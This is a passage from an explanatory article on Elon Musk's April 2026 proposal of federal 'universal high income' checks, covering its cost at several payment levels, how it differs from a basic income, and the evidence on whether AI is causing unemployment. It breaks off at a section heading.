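# Elon Musk's call for a federal "universal high income" to offset AI job losses (April 2026)

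## What Musk posted on April 17, 2026, and what he had said before

"Universal high income" is Elon Musk's name for a government payment to everyone, large enough for a comfortable life without a job. Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX and owns the social network X. He has used the phrase since 2023, mostly in forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) and robots will change the economy. On April 17, 2026, in a two-sentence post on X, he recommended the payment as US government policy.

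Musk's post consisted of two sentences, both reproduced in IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk Advocates Universal High Income Government Checks* (2026). In the first, he called a "Universal HIGH INCOME," paid by check from the federal government, "the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI." In the second, he addressed the objection that sending large checks to a whole population could raise prices. He predicted that the output of AI and robots would grow far more than the amount of money in circulation, and concluded that "there will not be inflation."

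Musk posted shortly after midnight Eastern time on Friday, April 17, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses* (2026), and the post was still pinned to the top of his profile when that article appeared. Some sources, including Widerquist's *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* (2026), give the date as Thursday, April 16. Time zones probably explain the difference, since it was still Thursday in Chicago and Los Angeles.

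Reported view counts for the post vary. IBTimes Australia reported more than 11 million views. The Washington Times (2026), in an item that its AI desk produced with AI assistance, reported 32 million within hours, and later coverage put the number at 38 million and then 68 million. These figures need not conflict, because view counts keep rising, and a post at the top of Musk's profile would keep collecting views as long as he left it there. A view means only that the post appeared on a screen, so the counts are good evidence that the idea spread but not of how many people considered it.

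Musk did not specify an amount, who would qualify, where the money would come from or when payments would start, and he did not mention any bill. Particle's *Musk Pushes 'Universal High Income' Government Checks to Offset AI Job Losses*, a news aggregator's summary of the coverage, includes no funding plan or response from the White House.

Journalists disagreed about who would get the checks. eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes ‘Universal High Income’ to Combat Rising AI Unemployment* described recurring checks to every citizen, which is what "universal" would normally mean. The Washington Times and Particle described checks to people whom AI had put out of work, which is a fair guess from the word "unemployment." These would be very different programs, because the first requires a list of citizens, while the second requires an office to decide, case by case, whether a worker lost a job because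 of AI, a recession or poor management. Musk's wording fits the first reading better, but he did not rule out the second. "Checks" could also mean either a single payment or monthly ones.

Yahoo Finance's *Elon Musk Says 'If AI/Robots Increase Output, Then You Must Issue Dollars'* recounts a reply in which Musk argued that handing out dollars causes trouble only when the supply of goods and services fails to grow along with the supply of money. Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a shocking message on AI and robots*, citing the financial news service Benzinga, quotes another reply in which he wrote that if machines raise output, "you must issue dollars to people or there will be massive disinflation." This is a stronger claim than the one in his post, where he had said that the checks would do no harm to prices. He was now saying that prices would go wrong without them, which would make the payments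 necessary for managing the economy as well as a kindness to the unemployed.

### The economic terms

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every citizen or resident, with no means test or work requirement. Most proposals keep the payment small. When Musk first took up the subject, *Elon Musk Thinks Automation Will Lead to a Universal Basic Income* (Morris, 2016) described the sum as enough for basic housing and food and little more. Musk uses "high" as a deliberate contrast with this.

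The money supply is the total of cash, bank deposits and similar balances that the public holds. The usual American measure is called M2.

Inflation is a general rise in prices. If a basket of ordinary purchases costs $100 one year and $105 the next, inflation is 5 percent. If the basket costs $107.10 the year after that, inflation has slowed to 2 percent. Economists call this slowdown disinflation. Deflation is a general fall in prices, as when the $100 basket drops to $98.

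Musk does not distinguish disinflation from deflation. His reply warns of "massive disinflation," but central banks try to bring about disinflation whenever prices are rising too fast, and few people would want the government to mail out money to prevent it. He describes output growing much faster than the dollars available to buy it, which would make prices fall outright. He almost certainly meant deflation, which economists do worry about because shoppers may put off purchases in the hope of lower prices, and debts become harder to repay when wages and prices fall.

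Elsewhere Musk has used the right word, "deflation," but defined it oddly. On the same Friday, a popular X account, DogeDesigner, posted a 59-second clip of him predicting that a universal high income would come with deflation. QOSHE's *Elon Musk Predicts Universal High Income And Deflation* (2026) reports that in the clip he explained deflation as "the ratio of the outputs of goods and services to the money supply." Deflation is a general fall in prices. A high ratio of output to money may help cause it, and Musk's inflation argument depends on whether it would.

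### From basic income to high income

Musk had made almost all the points in the April post before, some of them before he used the phrase "universal high income." In November 2016 he told CNBC that there was "a pretty good chance we end up with a universal basic income" or something similar because of automation. "I'm not sure what else one would do," he added, as quoted by Morris. He was cheerful about the result and expected people to have time for more complex and interesting things.

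Three months later he spoke at the World Government Summit, an annual gathering of officials and executives in Dubai. According to the organisers' account, *Elon Musk warns global governments about the future* (World Government Summit, 2017), he said that a universal basic income would have to come and that "I don't think we're going to have a choice." The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN, 2017) reproduces a longer passage from the magazine *Fast Company*. In it, Musk argued that robots will do more and more jobs better than people can, that the output of goods and services will be extremely high, and that "almost everything will get very cheap." He concluded that some kind of basic income will be necessary, but added that "these are not things I wish will happen."

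Musk had made most of the 2026 argument in Dubai in 2017, though he had not yet mentioned the money supply and spoke of a basic income rather than a high one. He also spoke at length there about a problem that he left out of the April post. He said that many people get their sense of purpose from their jobs, and that finding them another source of purpose would be a "much harder challenge" than paying them.

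He continued to support basic income for several years. *Elon Musk says AI will remove need for jobs* (McGlauflin and Abrams, 2023) cites a 2018 post in which he called universal income necessary "over time if AI takes over most human jobs," and similar remarks from 2021, when Tesla announced that it was working on the robot now called Optimus. Much of Musk's forecast of abundance depends on that robot.

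Musk changed the name in November 2023, during a conversation in London with Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, around the first international summit on AI safety. "We won't have universal basic income. We'll have universal high income," Musk said, calling the prospect "somewhat of a leveler, an equalizer." McGlauflin and Abrams noted at the time that he did not explain how the two incomes differ. According to a partial transcript on Dailymotion, he said that "there will come a point where no job is needed," and that people would work only if they wanted to for personal satisfaction. Sunak was less comfortable with this and replied that he thought work was a good thing because it gives people purpose.

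At the Viva Technology conference in Paris in May 2024, Musk forecast a high income for everyone as the better of two possible outcomes. "In a benign scenario, probably none of us will have a job," he said, and there would be no shortage of anything. He put the chance of that outcome at 80 percent, according to Fox Business' *Musk predicts AI will create 'universal high income'*, and said that in the other scenario, "all bets are off."

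On X, Musk tends to leave out the condition, as in two posts from 2025 that contain no "if." In August he wrote that there would be universal high income and that everyone would have "the best medical care, food, home, transport and everything else." On December 17 he replied to Ray Dalio, the hedge-fund founder, who had just promised $250 each to some 300,000 American children. The money was to go into "Trump Accounts," new savings accounts that the government opens with $1,000 for each child born from 2025 through 2028. Michael Dell, the computer maker, and his wife Susan had already pledged $6.25 billion. Musk called the Dells' gift a nice gesture but predicted "no poverty in the future and so no need to save money." *Elon Musk says there will be ‘no poverty’ in the future* (Pringle, 2025) includes both posts.

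He was more specific in a long interview on the podcast *People by WTF* in late 2025, and two things he said there fit poorly with the April post.

Asked about the US national debt, Musk said that only AI and robotics could solve it, and that the extra output would probably bring "significant deflation," as Fortune (2025) reported. He conceded that this had not started, because output was not yet growing fast enough to keep prices from rising while federal deficits of around $2 trillion a year added to the money supply. Fox Business' *Musk says AI and robotics are 'only' things that can solve* records his guess that it would take three years, possibly less. By that estimate, the checks could go out without raising prices from around the end of 2028. His April post gave no date for either the checks or the surge in output. The order matters because economists ordinarily expect inflation when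 checks go out before the goods exist.

The other is money itself. "I think money disappears as a concept, honestly," Musk said in the same interview, which Fortune (2025) also covered. He reasoned that money is a database for allocating labor, and that a society whose machines can satisfy every need has no labor to allocate. But a federal check is only useful if money still buys things and some people would otherwise have too little of it. He may intend the checks to support people until prices stop mattering. IBTimes Australia read him that way and called the checks a bridge. That reading is sensible, though he has not said how long the checks would have to continue or how the government would know they were no longer needed.

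By January 2026, Musk was giving personal financial advice based on the forecast. "Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years," he told Peter Diamandis, host of the podcast *Moonshots*. "It won't matter." Fortune (2026) noted that nearly every financial professional recommends the opposite. The same month, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he called AI and robotics the only way to give everyone a very high standard of living. *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported the speech and noted that Musk had said little about how the income would work.

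At the Abundance Summit in March, he said that "we" would "basically just issue money to people" and predicted deflation. Benzinga's *Elon Musk Bets On Human Workforce As AI, Robotics Boost Productivity* (2026) took "we" to mean Tesla, which is hard to believe. The wording is so close to that of the clip DogeDesigner posted on April 17 that the two may well come from the same appearance, and in the clip he is plainly talking about an income for the whole public. He also repeats in the clip his estimate of an 80 percent chance that things turn out well.

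The April post went further than Musk's earlier statements, though not as far as the headlines suggested. From 2023 on, he had mostly predicted that a high income *would* exist, without calling on anyone to bring it about. In April he called it the best policy and named the federal government as the payer, which IBTimes Australia judged his most explicit endorsement of federal checks to date. The recommendation drew questions about cost within hours. Musk held to it, and by June he was proposing payments straight from the Treasury, as Mullick (2026) reports in *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy*.

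### The first reactions

Sanjeev Sanyal, a former principal economic adviser to India's finance ministry, replied that the plan "will bankrupt any government that attempts it" and that AI, like earlier technologies, would create new jobs; Business Today (2026) carried his reply the same day. Free-market writers objected to both the premise and the remedy, and Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026) argued that mass joblessness would come from paying people a lot not to work, not from AI. Pratyush Rai, who heads the software company Merlin AI, pointed out that people with equally large checks would still bid for the same houses and school places. Andrew Yang, who ran for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination on his own basic income plan, was the best-known supporter and wanted it "ASAP." Democrats in Congress were less enthusiastic. Representative Ro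 Khanna of California took up the question of taxing billionaires, and a week later Semafor's *Progressives skeptical of tech billionaires’ UBI support* (2026) found House progressives doubtful that Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, were sincere. Some who favor cash payments on principle also had doubts. Widerquist, a longtime scholar of basic income, thought the inflation forecast possible but "naïve," and Dramé (2026), in *What Would Henry George Say?*, granted that it had some merit for goods that factories can make more of, but none for land.

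Several news reports described broad opposition to Musk among economists, but the only economist they cited was Sanyal, who had posted his objections on X. Fox Business wrote that "many economists" disagreed with Musk, quoted Sanyal, and then turned to Rai, who is a chief executive. The Miami Herald article has a section on why economists were "pushing back hard," but Sanyal is the only economist it names. Particle wrote of economists "such as" him. Sanyal's objections may be right, and other economists may well share them.

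## What a universal high income would pay, and how it differs from a basic income

A government acting on Musk's post would have to decide who gets the money, how much and how often, whether to tax it, and which existing benefits to cut in exchange. Musk has said little beyond that the federal government should pay and that it should give people money rather than food or housing. In July 2026 he told Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, that the Treasury should "issue people checks" if AI removes most of the need for human labor. Barrington (2026), in *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington*, notes that Musk again left the details open.

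Musk has not specified an amount beyond the word "high." Even sympathetic readers have struggled to find a dollar figure, according to the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a radical fix for an AI-dominated economy*. He prefers to describe what people will own. He told X users that everyone could have a penthouse, as eWeek reported, and told The Economist that "anyone can have anything they think of." *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview* (Novak, 2026) identifies the second remark as one of his familiar themes. Neither remark establishes how large the payment would be, because that depends on prices. If robots made houses as cheaply as Musk expects, $15,000 a year might buy a comfortable life. At 2026 prices, it would not cover the rent on a one-bedroom apartment in many large cities.

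Musk calls the payments an "income," so they would presumably be regular, but he has not said whether checks would come monthly or yearly, or for how many years. He told The Economist that "money won't matter in 2036," which, if true, would make the payments pointless after about a decade.

He has not said whether the checks would be taxed either. The federal government taxes unemployment benefits but did not tax the stimulus checks of 2020 and 2021. If the payment were taxed, a surgeon would keep less of it than someone with no other income, and the Treasury would recover part of the cost.

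Replacing existing benefits with the check could leave some poor people worse off. A retiree who receives $24,000 a year from Social Security would lose $8,000 if a $16,000 check replaced her whole pension. Karl Widerquist and the economist Jack Rossbach, in a 2026 study of what a basic income would cost, suggest a "hold-harmless" rule. Under it, the check would replace only the first $16,000 of her pension, and she would keep the other $8,000. They would leave medical care, education and veterans' benefits unchanged. Musk has not said what he would do with any of these programs.

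### Everyone, or only people displaced by AI

The choice of recipients changes the cost more than any other choice. If each recipient got $50,000 a year, paying all of the roughly 270 million American adults would cost $13.5 trillion a year, while paying ten million people who had lost their jobs to AI would cost $500 billion. Some news reports on Musk's post described the first program, and others described the second.

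Paying only people who lose their jobs would cost less, but a high payment could leave them better off than many people who are still working. The median American adult had an income of about $40,000 in 2024. If laid-off workers received $50,000, a warehouse worker earning $40,000 would have good reason to hope for a layoff. The program would also have to decide whether to cover graduates who never find a first job and freelance illustrators who still have clients but earn half their old rate. Widerquist thinks automation does most of its damage through low wages and insecure work rather than unemployment. If he is right, a payment to the jobless alone would miss most of the people it should help.

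Like Musk, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has left unclear whether everyone would be paid. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) quotes him as writing that lasting job losses would probably call for income support for "a significant fraction of the labor force." That sounds like a program for some people, but in the next sentence he gives universal basic income as an example of how to provide that support.

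In June, Musk wrote that it would be better "to send money directly to the people from the Treasury," as Mullick reported, and "the people" suggests that everybody would qualify. His July phrase, "issue people checks," is no more specific. The question came up again in August, but Musk does not seem to have answered it. Colliander (2026), in *Musks radikala AI-plan får stöd av kryptoförespråkare*, an article for the Swedish business site Realtid, returned to the April post because AI-related job cuts were mounting and cryptocurrency advocates had begun to cite it. Later that month, the blogger Denny Carter asked whether Musk knows that "universal" means everyone. Carter (2026), in *Elon Musk's Universal Income Advocacy Can't Be Taken Seriously*, has a very low opinion of Musk's politics and cites no new statement by him about who would get the checks.

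On September 29, outside the White House, Musk again predicted that people would receive a high income rather than a basic one. When he added that everyone would have better medical care than he has now, a reporter called out, "Not if they haven't got a job." Musk replied that jobs have always changed, according to *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare* (Stanciuc, 2026). The answer was odd because his proposal assumes mass unemployment. He could have said that the checks would go to people with and without jobs.

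Musk did specify recipients when he pledged in October to give one SpaceX share to every child in America in 2027 (Nitzberg, 2026, *Elon Musk pledges to give every child in America a SpaceX share*), but that is a private gift and has no bearing on who would get a federal check. An earlier plan for federal checks did have a rule. In February 2025, the Trump administration considered sharing out part of the savings from DOGE, the cost-cutting effort that Musk led, and Barrington puts the most generous version at $5,000 for each tax-paying household. Limiting checks to those households would have left out people too poor to owe income tax, who are the people a basic income is mainly for.

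Musk's forecast that nobody will need a job is another reason to think he means the payment for everyone, since nearly everyone would then be displaced.

### Is a high income still a basic income?

If the checks go to everyone, they look a lot like a universal basic income. Widerquist writes that a universal high income "is really just a good UBI." He and the Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs have argued for decades for the highest basic income an economy can sustain, and neither thought a larger payment needed a new name.

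His argument depends on which of two meanings "basic" has. It can mean enough for basic needs, such as food and a place to live, and a high income is clearly not basic in that sense. It can also mean a floor under whatever else a person earns. Without a basic income, the lowest possible income is zero. With one of $16,000, the lowest is $16,000, and anyone who works or owns property has more. A payment of $100,000 would raise the floor to $100,000, but it would still be basic in this second sense, because someone with nothing else would still have the lowest income in the country.

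Widerquist adds that advocates disagree about how large a UBI must be. Some definitions set no minimum, while others require at least enough for basic needs. Musk's payment would seem to qualify under either kind of definition, provided that it goes to everyone unconditionally and not only to displaced workers.

Fox Business called a high income "a significant leap" from Andrew Yang's version of UBI. On this view, a basic income supplements wages by covering essentials, whereas many supporters of a high income want to end the need to work altogether.

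The same check can replace wages for some people and supplement them for others, which is a problem for this view. A payment of $16,000 might let a frugal 60-year-old retire early, while one of $50,000 would only supplement a surgeon's salary. Musk also does not ask anyone to stop working. He says that work will be optional, and people who chose to work would presumably keep their earnings on top of the check, as they would under Widerquist's plan.

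Still, Fox Business was pointing at a real difference between supplementing wages and replacing them, though both payments may fit one definition. A worker can get by if Congress freezes a supplement for a few years, but someone who lives on the check alone needs it to keep up with rents and medical bills. A replacement for wages is much harder to finance because it has to rise with those expenses when few people earn wages for the government to tax.

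### The cost at four payment levels

Musk has not named a figure, so the table shows the cost of a range of possible payments. It assumes 270 million adults, a gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything the economy produces in a year) of $31 trillion, roughly the 2025 level, and the $7 trillion the federal government spent in fiscal 2025.

| Annual payment per adult | Gross cost per year | Share of GDP | Share of federal spending |
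| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $12,000 | $3.2 trillion | 10% | 46% |
| $30,000 | $8.1 trillion | 26% | 116% |
| $50,000 | $13.5 trillion | 44% | 193% |
| $100,000 | $27 trillion | 87% | 386% |

The lowest figure matches the $1,000 a month that Yang proposed in his 2020 campaign. It is not a high income, since it falls below the official poverty line, which was $15,940 for a person living alone in 2024. Payments of $30,000 would cost more than the federal government now spends in total. A payment of $50,000 would exceed the median adult's income, and may be the lowest that counts as high. Half-size payments for the country's 73 million children would add about 14 percent to each total.

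Dividing all of GDP equally among adults would give each about $115,000, but some of that money has to keep going to factories, roads and schools. So $100,000 is close to the most that today's economy could provide to every adult, however the government funded it.

### Gross and net cost

These are gross costs, meaning the size of the check times the number of people who get one. They overstate what a tax-funded program would take from people. In a country of two people, say Ana has no income and Ben earns $100,000. The government sends each of them $20,000 and raises the $40,000 by taxing Ben. Ana ends up with $20,000. Ben pays $40,000, gets $20,000 back and ends up with $80,000. The gross cost is $40,000, but the net cost is $20,000, the amount that moved from Ben to Ana. If the government had skipped Ben's check and taxed him only $20,000, they would have ended up with the same amounts,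 $20,000 for Ana and $80,000 for Ben.

Widerquist and Rossbach are right that the net figure shows how much one group gives up for another, but they go a little far in regarding gross cost as no real cost. The government in the example has to levy a tax of $40,000 rather than $20,000, and high tax rates can affect how much people work.

Their study prices a payment of $16,000 a year for each adult and $8,000 for each child, just enough to lift everyone over the official poverty line. The gross cost is $4.86 trillion. To find the net cost, they imagine a special tax that takes half of a household's other income and stops once the household has paid back its whole grant. For a household below that point,

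net benefit = grant − 0.5 × other income.

A single adult with no other income keeps the full $16,000. One who earns $20,000 pays back $10,000 in tax and is $6,000 better off. At $32,000 the tax equals the grant, so the program costs the government nothing for a single adult who earns that much or more. A parent with one child, whose grant is $24,000, breaks even at $48,000.

Widerquist and Rossbach then apply the formula to each household in a Census Bureau survey of 2024 incomes, weighting the answers to represent the whole country. About 210 million people live in households at or past the break-even point, so their grants add nothing to the net cost. The remaining 130 million people receive $1.81 trillion and pay back $1.03 trillion of it. The net cost is therefore $784 billion, or 2.67 percent of that year's GDP and 11.6 percent of federal spending. The grants would cut the official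 poverty rate from 10.6 percent to about zero.

The estimate has limits, most of which Widerquist and Rossbach acknowledge. They do not specify who would pay the $784 billion or model how people and employers would respond. Their special tax would also be added to existing taxes, so a family of four near its break-even point would lose almost 70 cents of each extra dollar it earned. Lowering that rate would raise the cost.

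The estimate also assumes a poverty-line payment, and the cost rises quickly above that level. Raising the grant by half, to $24,000 per adult and $12,000 per child, more than doubles the estimated net cost, to $1.93 trillion or 6.59 percent of GDP, because each recipient gets more and 25 million more households fall below the break-even point. A single adult on the median income of $40,000 gains nothing from the $16,000 version. With a $50,000 check and the same 50 percent tax, that adult would come out $30,000 ahead, which would add to the net cost.

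Widerquist writes that 9 percent of GDP, which is what a poverty-line payment would have cost half a century ago, could now fund "a pretty high UBI." A linear extrapolation from the study's two estimates puts that UBI at no more than about $29,000 per adult. This would greatly improve the lives of poor Americans, but it is well below the median income.

The lower, net figures do not apply to Musk's version, because they depend on a tax that takes the money back from people who do not need it, and he has not proposed one. If the Treasury simply issued the dollars, Ben would keep his $20,000. Leaving aside any effect on prices, the relevant cost would be the full gross amount in the table above.

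Mass unemployment would also push the program's net cost up toward its gross cost. In the study, a single adult who earns $40,000 costs the program nothing. If the worker loses that job to AI and finds no other, the cost becomes $16,000 a year. Ten million such layoffs would add $160 billion a year, a fifth of the study's estimate, even if the payment stayed at the basic level.

Musk would reply that the economy will be far larger by then. In the penthouse exchange that eWeek quoted, he predicted output "several orders of magnitude higher" than today's. If output grew by just one order of magnitude, or tenfold, paying every adult $100,000 at today's prices would take about 9 percent of GDP, a smaller share than $12,000 would take now. The checks would be hardest to afford if the layoffs came years before the extra output.

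## Whether AI is causing the unemployment the checks are meant for

Musk recommended the checks as a response to "unemployment caused by AI." One measure of that unemployment comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that counts the layoffs employers announce. By its count, American employers blamed AI for more than 27,000 job cuts in the first three months of 2026, the Miami Herald reported. That is a small number compared with the roughly 1.7 million people they lay off or discharge in an ordinary month.

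The count has grown a lot since then. 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, gives Challenger's latest figures as 20,992 cuts attributed to AI in November and 142,393 from January through November. The total for all of 2025 was 54,836, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026).

*Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) counts 692,510 announced job cuts in total through November 2026, 41 percent fewer than in the same months of 2025. More than half of that drop came from government, where the DOGE cuts had raised the 2025 total. AI now accounts for 21 percent of announced cuts, partly because other cuts have fallen.

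Unemployment is low. The unemployment rate is the number of people looking for work divided by the number who are working or looking. It was 4.0 percent in November, down from 4.1 percent in October. The rate has been under 5 percent since September 2021, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

The unemployment rate fell to 4 percent in November even though employers shed 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The rate fell because the labor force shrank by about 178,000. In a town with 95 workers and 5 job seekers, unemployment is 5 percent. If one of the seekers gives up, it drops to about 4 percent, although nobody has found a job. The American labor force shrank by 1 million over the year. Retirement and lower immigration may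 explain much of that, but some of those who left may have given up looking for work.

*‘Welcome to the new zero’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites economists who say that, with so few new workers, the economy may need almost no new jobs to keep unemployment steady. Economists read the same report in opposite ways. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong" because employers were running out of people to hire. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak" and described a "low hire, low fire" economy. If Long is right, AI could be harming people who need a first job while adding very little to layoffs. Irwin and Brown (2026) raise the same possibility in *1m+ missing jobs*.

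### What the layoff count measures

Challenger counts a job cut as caused by AI if the employer says it was, without checking whether the company has software that can do the work. An executive who hired too many people in 2022 may prefer to tell investors about automation rather than weak sales, so Challenger's count of AI job cuts could easily be too high. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor-data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that she does not see evidence in the data of AI replacing workers on a large scale.

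The count also includes planned cuts to jobs that still exist. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Consumer-products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, their most since at least 2012, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, led all states. This one four-year plan probably explains a good part of November's jump. Employers had attributed only about 8,700 cuts to AI from August through October combined. Companies also sometimes reverse their cuts. TechSpot reports that Ford and Klarna are among those rehiring people after the systems that replaced them did worse.

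The count can also be too low. It leaves out companies that shrink without an announcement, employers who cite "restructuring" when the reason is AI, and freelancers who lose clients. Most importantly, it leaves out people who were never hired. If a bank hires 30 junior programmers in a year instead of its usual 50, the 20 missing jobs aren't counted because no one was laid off.

### Studies of hiring, unemployment and pay

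Researchers find much clearer signs of AI's effect in hiring than in layoffs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. They followed a fixed set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any month, from January 2021 through June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could take over.

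Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell about 11 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew about 10 percent. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. A year earlier, the gap was 15 percent. It comes mostly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than letting more of them go, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

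The same researchers found no sign of job losses across the whole economy. Total employment in their sample rose about 6 percent over the period, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose about 4 percent.

AI may not have caused all of the 19 percent difference between the two groups of workers. The gap narrows when the researchers account for how much education each occupation requires. Some of it appeared before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP records do. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write in *No Widespread Displacement* that they cannot yet say definitively what caused it.

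A study of programmers offers better evidence of cause and effect. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) examines GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant that went on sale to large companies in January 2023. (Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.) Early buyers were already hiring faster than other companies, so comparing buyers with non-buyers would be misleading. The study relies instead on the timing of contract reviews. All 5,414 companies in it were already GitHub customers, and their review schedules dated from before Copilot existed. Companies with earlier reviews were more likely to buy Copilot early for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans, somewhat as if they had been chosen at random.

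A year after their review, companies were 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than companies still waiting for theirs, and they hired 7.6 percent fewer technical workers a month. The review led only a minority of them to buy Copilot, so the effect on those companies must be larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that they hired 29 percent fewer technical workers, or about 39 a quarter instead of 55. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 percent, while hiring of experienced ones held up. Nobody seems to have lost a job as a result, since departures did not rise. The drop in hiring came to less than 0.2 percent of a typical company's workforce each quarter.

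They also found that a general slump accounts for at least half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022. Companies that never bought Copilot also cut their monthly hiring, from 2.7 percent of their workforce to 1.8 percent. Ignoring the slump would greatly overstate AI's effect, which is a reason to treat the ADP gap with some care. But the Copilot data end in June 2025, when the tool mostly completed lines of code and answered questions. Coding agents that finish whole tasks on their own came into wide use later, so AI's effect in 2026 could well be larger.

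Slower hiring also makes unemployment last longer. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a commentary from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, reports that unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not losing jobs faster than others.

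Not every study finds an effect. Larry Fink, who runs the investment firm BlackRock, worried that the graduates of 2026 could face their highest unemployment in years. Fairlie and Wu (2026) tested this in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, using the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without a degree. Including graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate still showed no significant increase in 2026.

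Both this result and the payroll study's could be right if AI is pushing young people into worse jobs rather than out of work. A computer science graduate who cannot find a programming job and goes to work in a coffee shop would be missing from the exposed occupations in the ADP records but would still count as employed in the household survey.

The studies disagree more sharply about pay. The Stanford group found that firms changed how many young workers they employed but left base pay mostly unchanged. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) of the investment firm Apollo compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They found that after 2023, real wage growth fell 6.7 percent in occupations where people use AI heavily, and 10.7 percent among the lowest-paid quarter of workers. They detected no effect on employment. The two studies may be measuring different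 effects, because an occupation's average can hide what happens to its youngest workers. Edlich and Slok's result fits Widerquist's view that automation hurts workers mostly through low pay.

By late 2026, there was decent evidence that AI was making it harder to start a career in some white-collar occupations, but almost none that it had put large numbers of people out of work. Musk's case for paying every adult therefore depends on a forecast of future job losses.

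### The argument that new work will appear

Sanjeev Sanyal, an Indian economist, objected to Musk's post the day it appeared and accused him of the lump-of-labor fallacy, the Miami Herald reports. This is the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do, so each task a machine takes over is a job permanently lost. About 40 percent of American workers were on farms in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent are today. The rest have other jobs because machines made food cheaper, people spent the savings on other things, and producing those things required workers.

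The argument that the amount of work is not fixed is a good answer to people who add up the jobs AI can do and predict that many workers will be idle. It is a weaker answer to Musk, who can agree that people will always want new things as long as he also believes that machines will make them. Tractors replaced farmhands but could not do the car factory jobs that farmhands moved into. A sufficiently capable AI might be able to do the new jobs as well as the old ones.

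Reason takes up this reply and argues that machines have taken over human tasks for about 300 years, yet there are more jobs now than ever. Its example is translation, which computers have done fairly well for a long time. When the journalist Timothy Lee looked at the industry in 2023, prices had fallen and customers were buying more translation. Some translators had moved into legal and medical texts, where a human still had to check the result. Some used AI to work faster, and some quit.

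The translators' example shows that a trade can survive a good deal of automation, but it dates from 2023, and AI has improved enormously since. Moving into legal and medical texts helps translators only as long as that work requires a human. The machines of the past three centuries could each do only a few things, so their history is good evidence about similar machines but weaker evidence about one that can learn almost any job.

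Reason argues that some jobs will survive whatever machines can do, because people like dealing with people. Employers have not automated many jobs that they already could. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, and fans still pay to watch humans play. But it is unclear how many jobs this preference would protect. Many customers would pay a little extra for a human waiter, and some patients would pay a lot for a human nurse, but hardly anyone cares who processes an insurance claim.

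Steve Hanke, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, gives a simpler reason to doubt that AI will cause mass layoffs. He told Business Insider that replacing everybody with AI would cost companies more than employing them, because AI uses so much power, water and equipment, TechSpot reports. That may be true of many jobs at 2026 prices, but the cost of using AI for a given task has been falling quickly, so it is not a reason to expect those jobs to last.

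Guy Berger, who writes about the labor market, also doubts that mass unemployment is coming. In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (Berger 2026), he expects a long series of painful changes, some of them fast, but nothing that is both as bad as the years after the 2008 financial crisis and longer-lasting. He asks people who predict both rapid growth and mass unemployment where all the extra output would go, since people without wages cannot buy it. Musk's answer is that they would buy it with government checks. His forecast therefore depends on the checks, because without them or something like them, businesses would have less reason to build so many machines.

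Musk has used the historical argument himself. Outside the White House on September 29, he said that "jobs have always changed" and gave the example of human computers, people who did calculations for a living. Whole buildings of them once worked out bank interest by hand, Hilotin recounts in *Elon Musk*, and a laptop with a spreadsheet now does the work far faster. According to Stanciuc, Musk added that nobody wants those jobs back.

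The example of human computers weakens the April post's argument, because the disappearance of their occupation did not leave a permanent group of unemployed people. If AI affects other jobs in the same way, displaced workers will need unemployment benefits and perhaps retraining for a year or two, and most people will not need any support.

The two statements are consistent if Musk means that jobs will change for a while and then mostly disappear. There is some support for this reading. According to the Miami Herald, he described the current job losses as a downside of the transition, and Hilotin takes him to expect strong demand for human labor while it lasts. But then the example of the human computers doesn't apply to the period the checks are meant for. The human computers found other work because there was plenty that machines could not do, and Musk forecasts that hardly any such work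 will be left by then.

### If machines can do every job more cheaply

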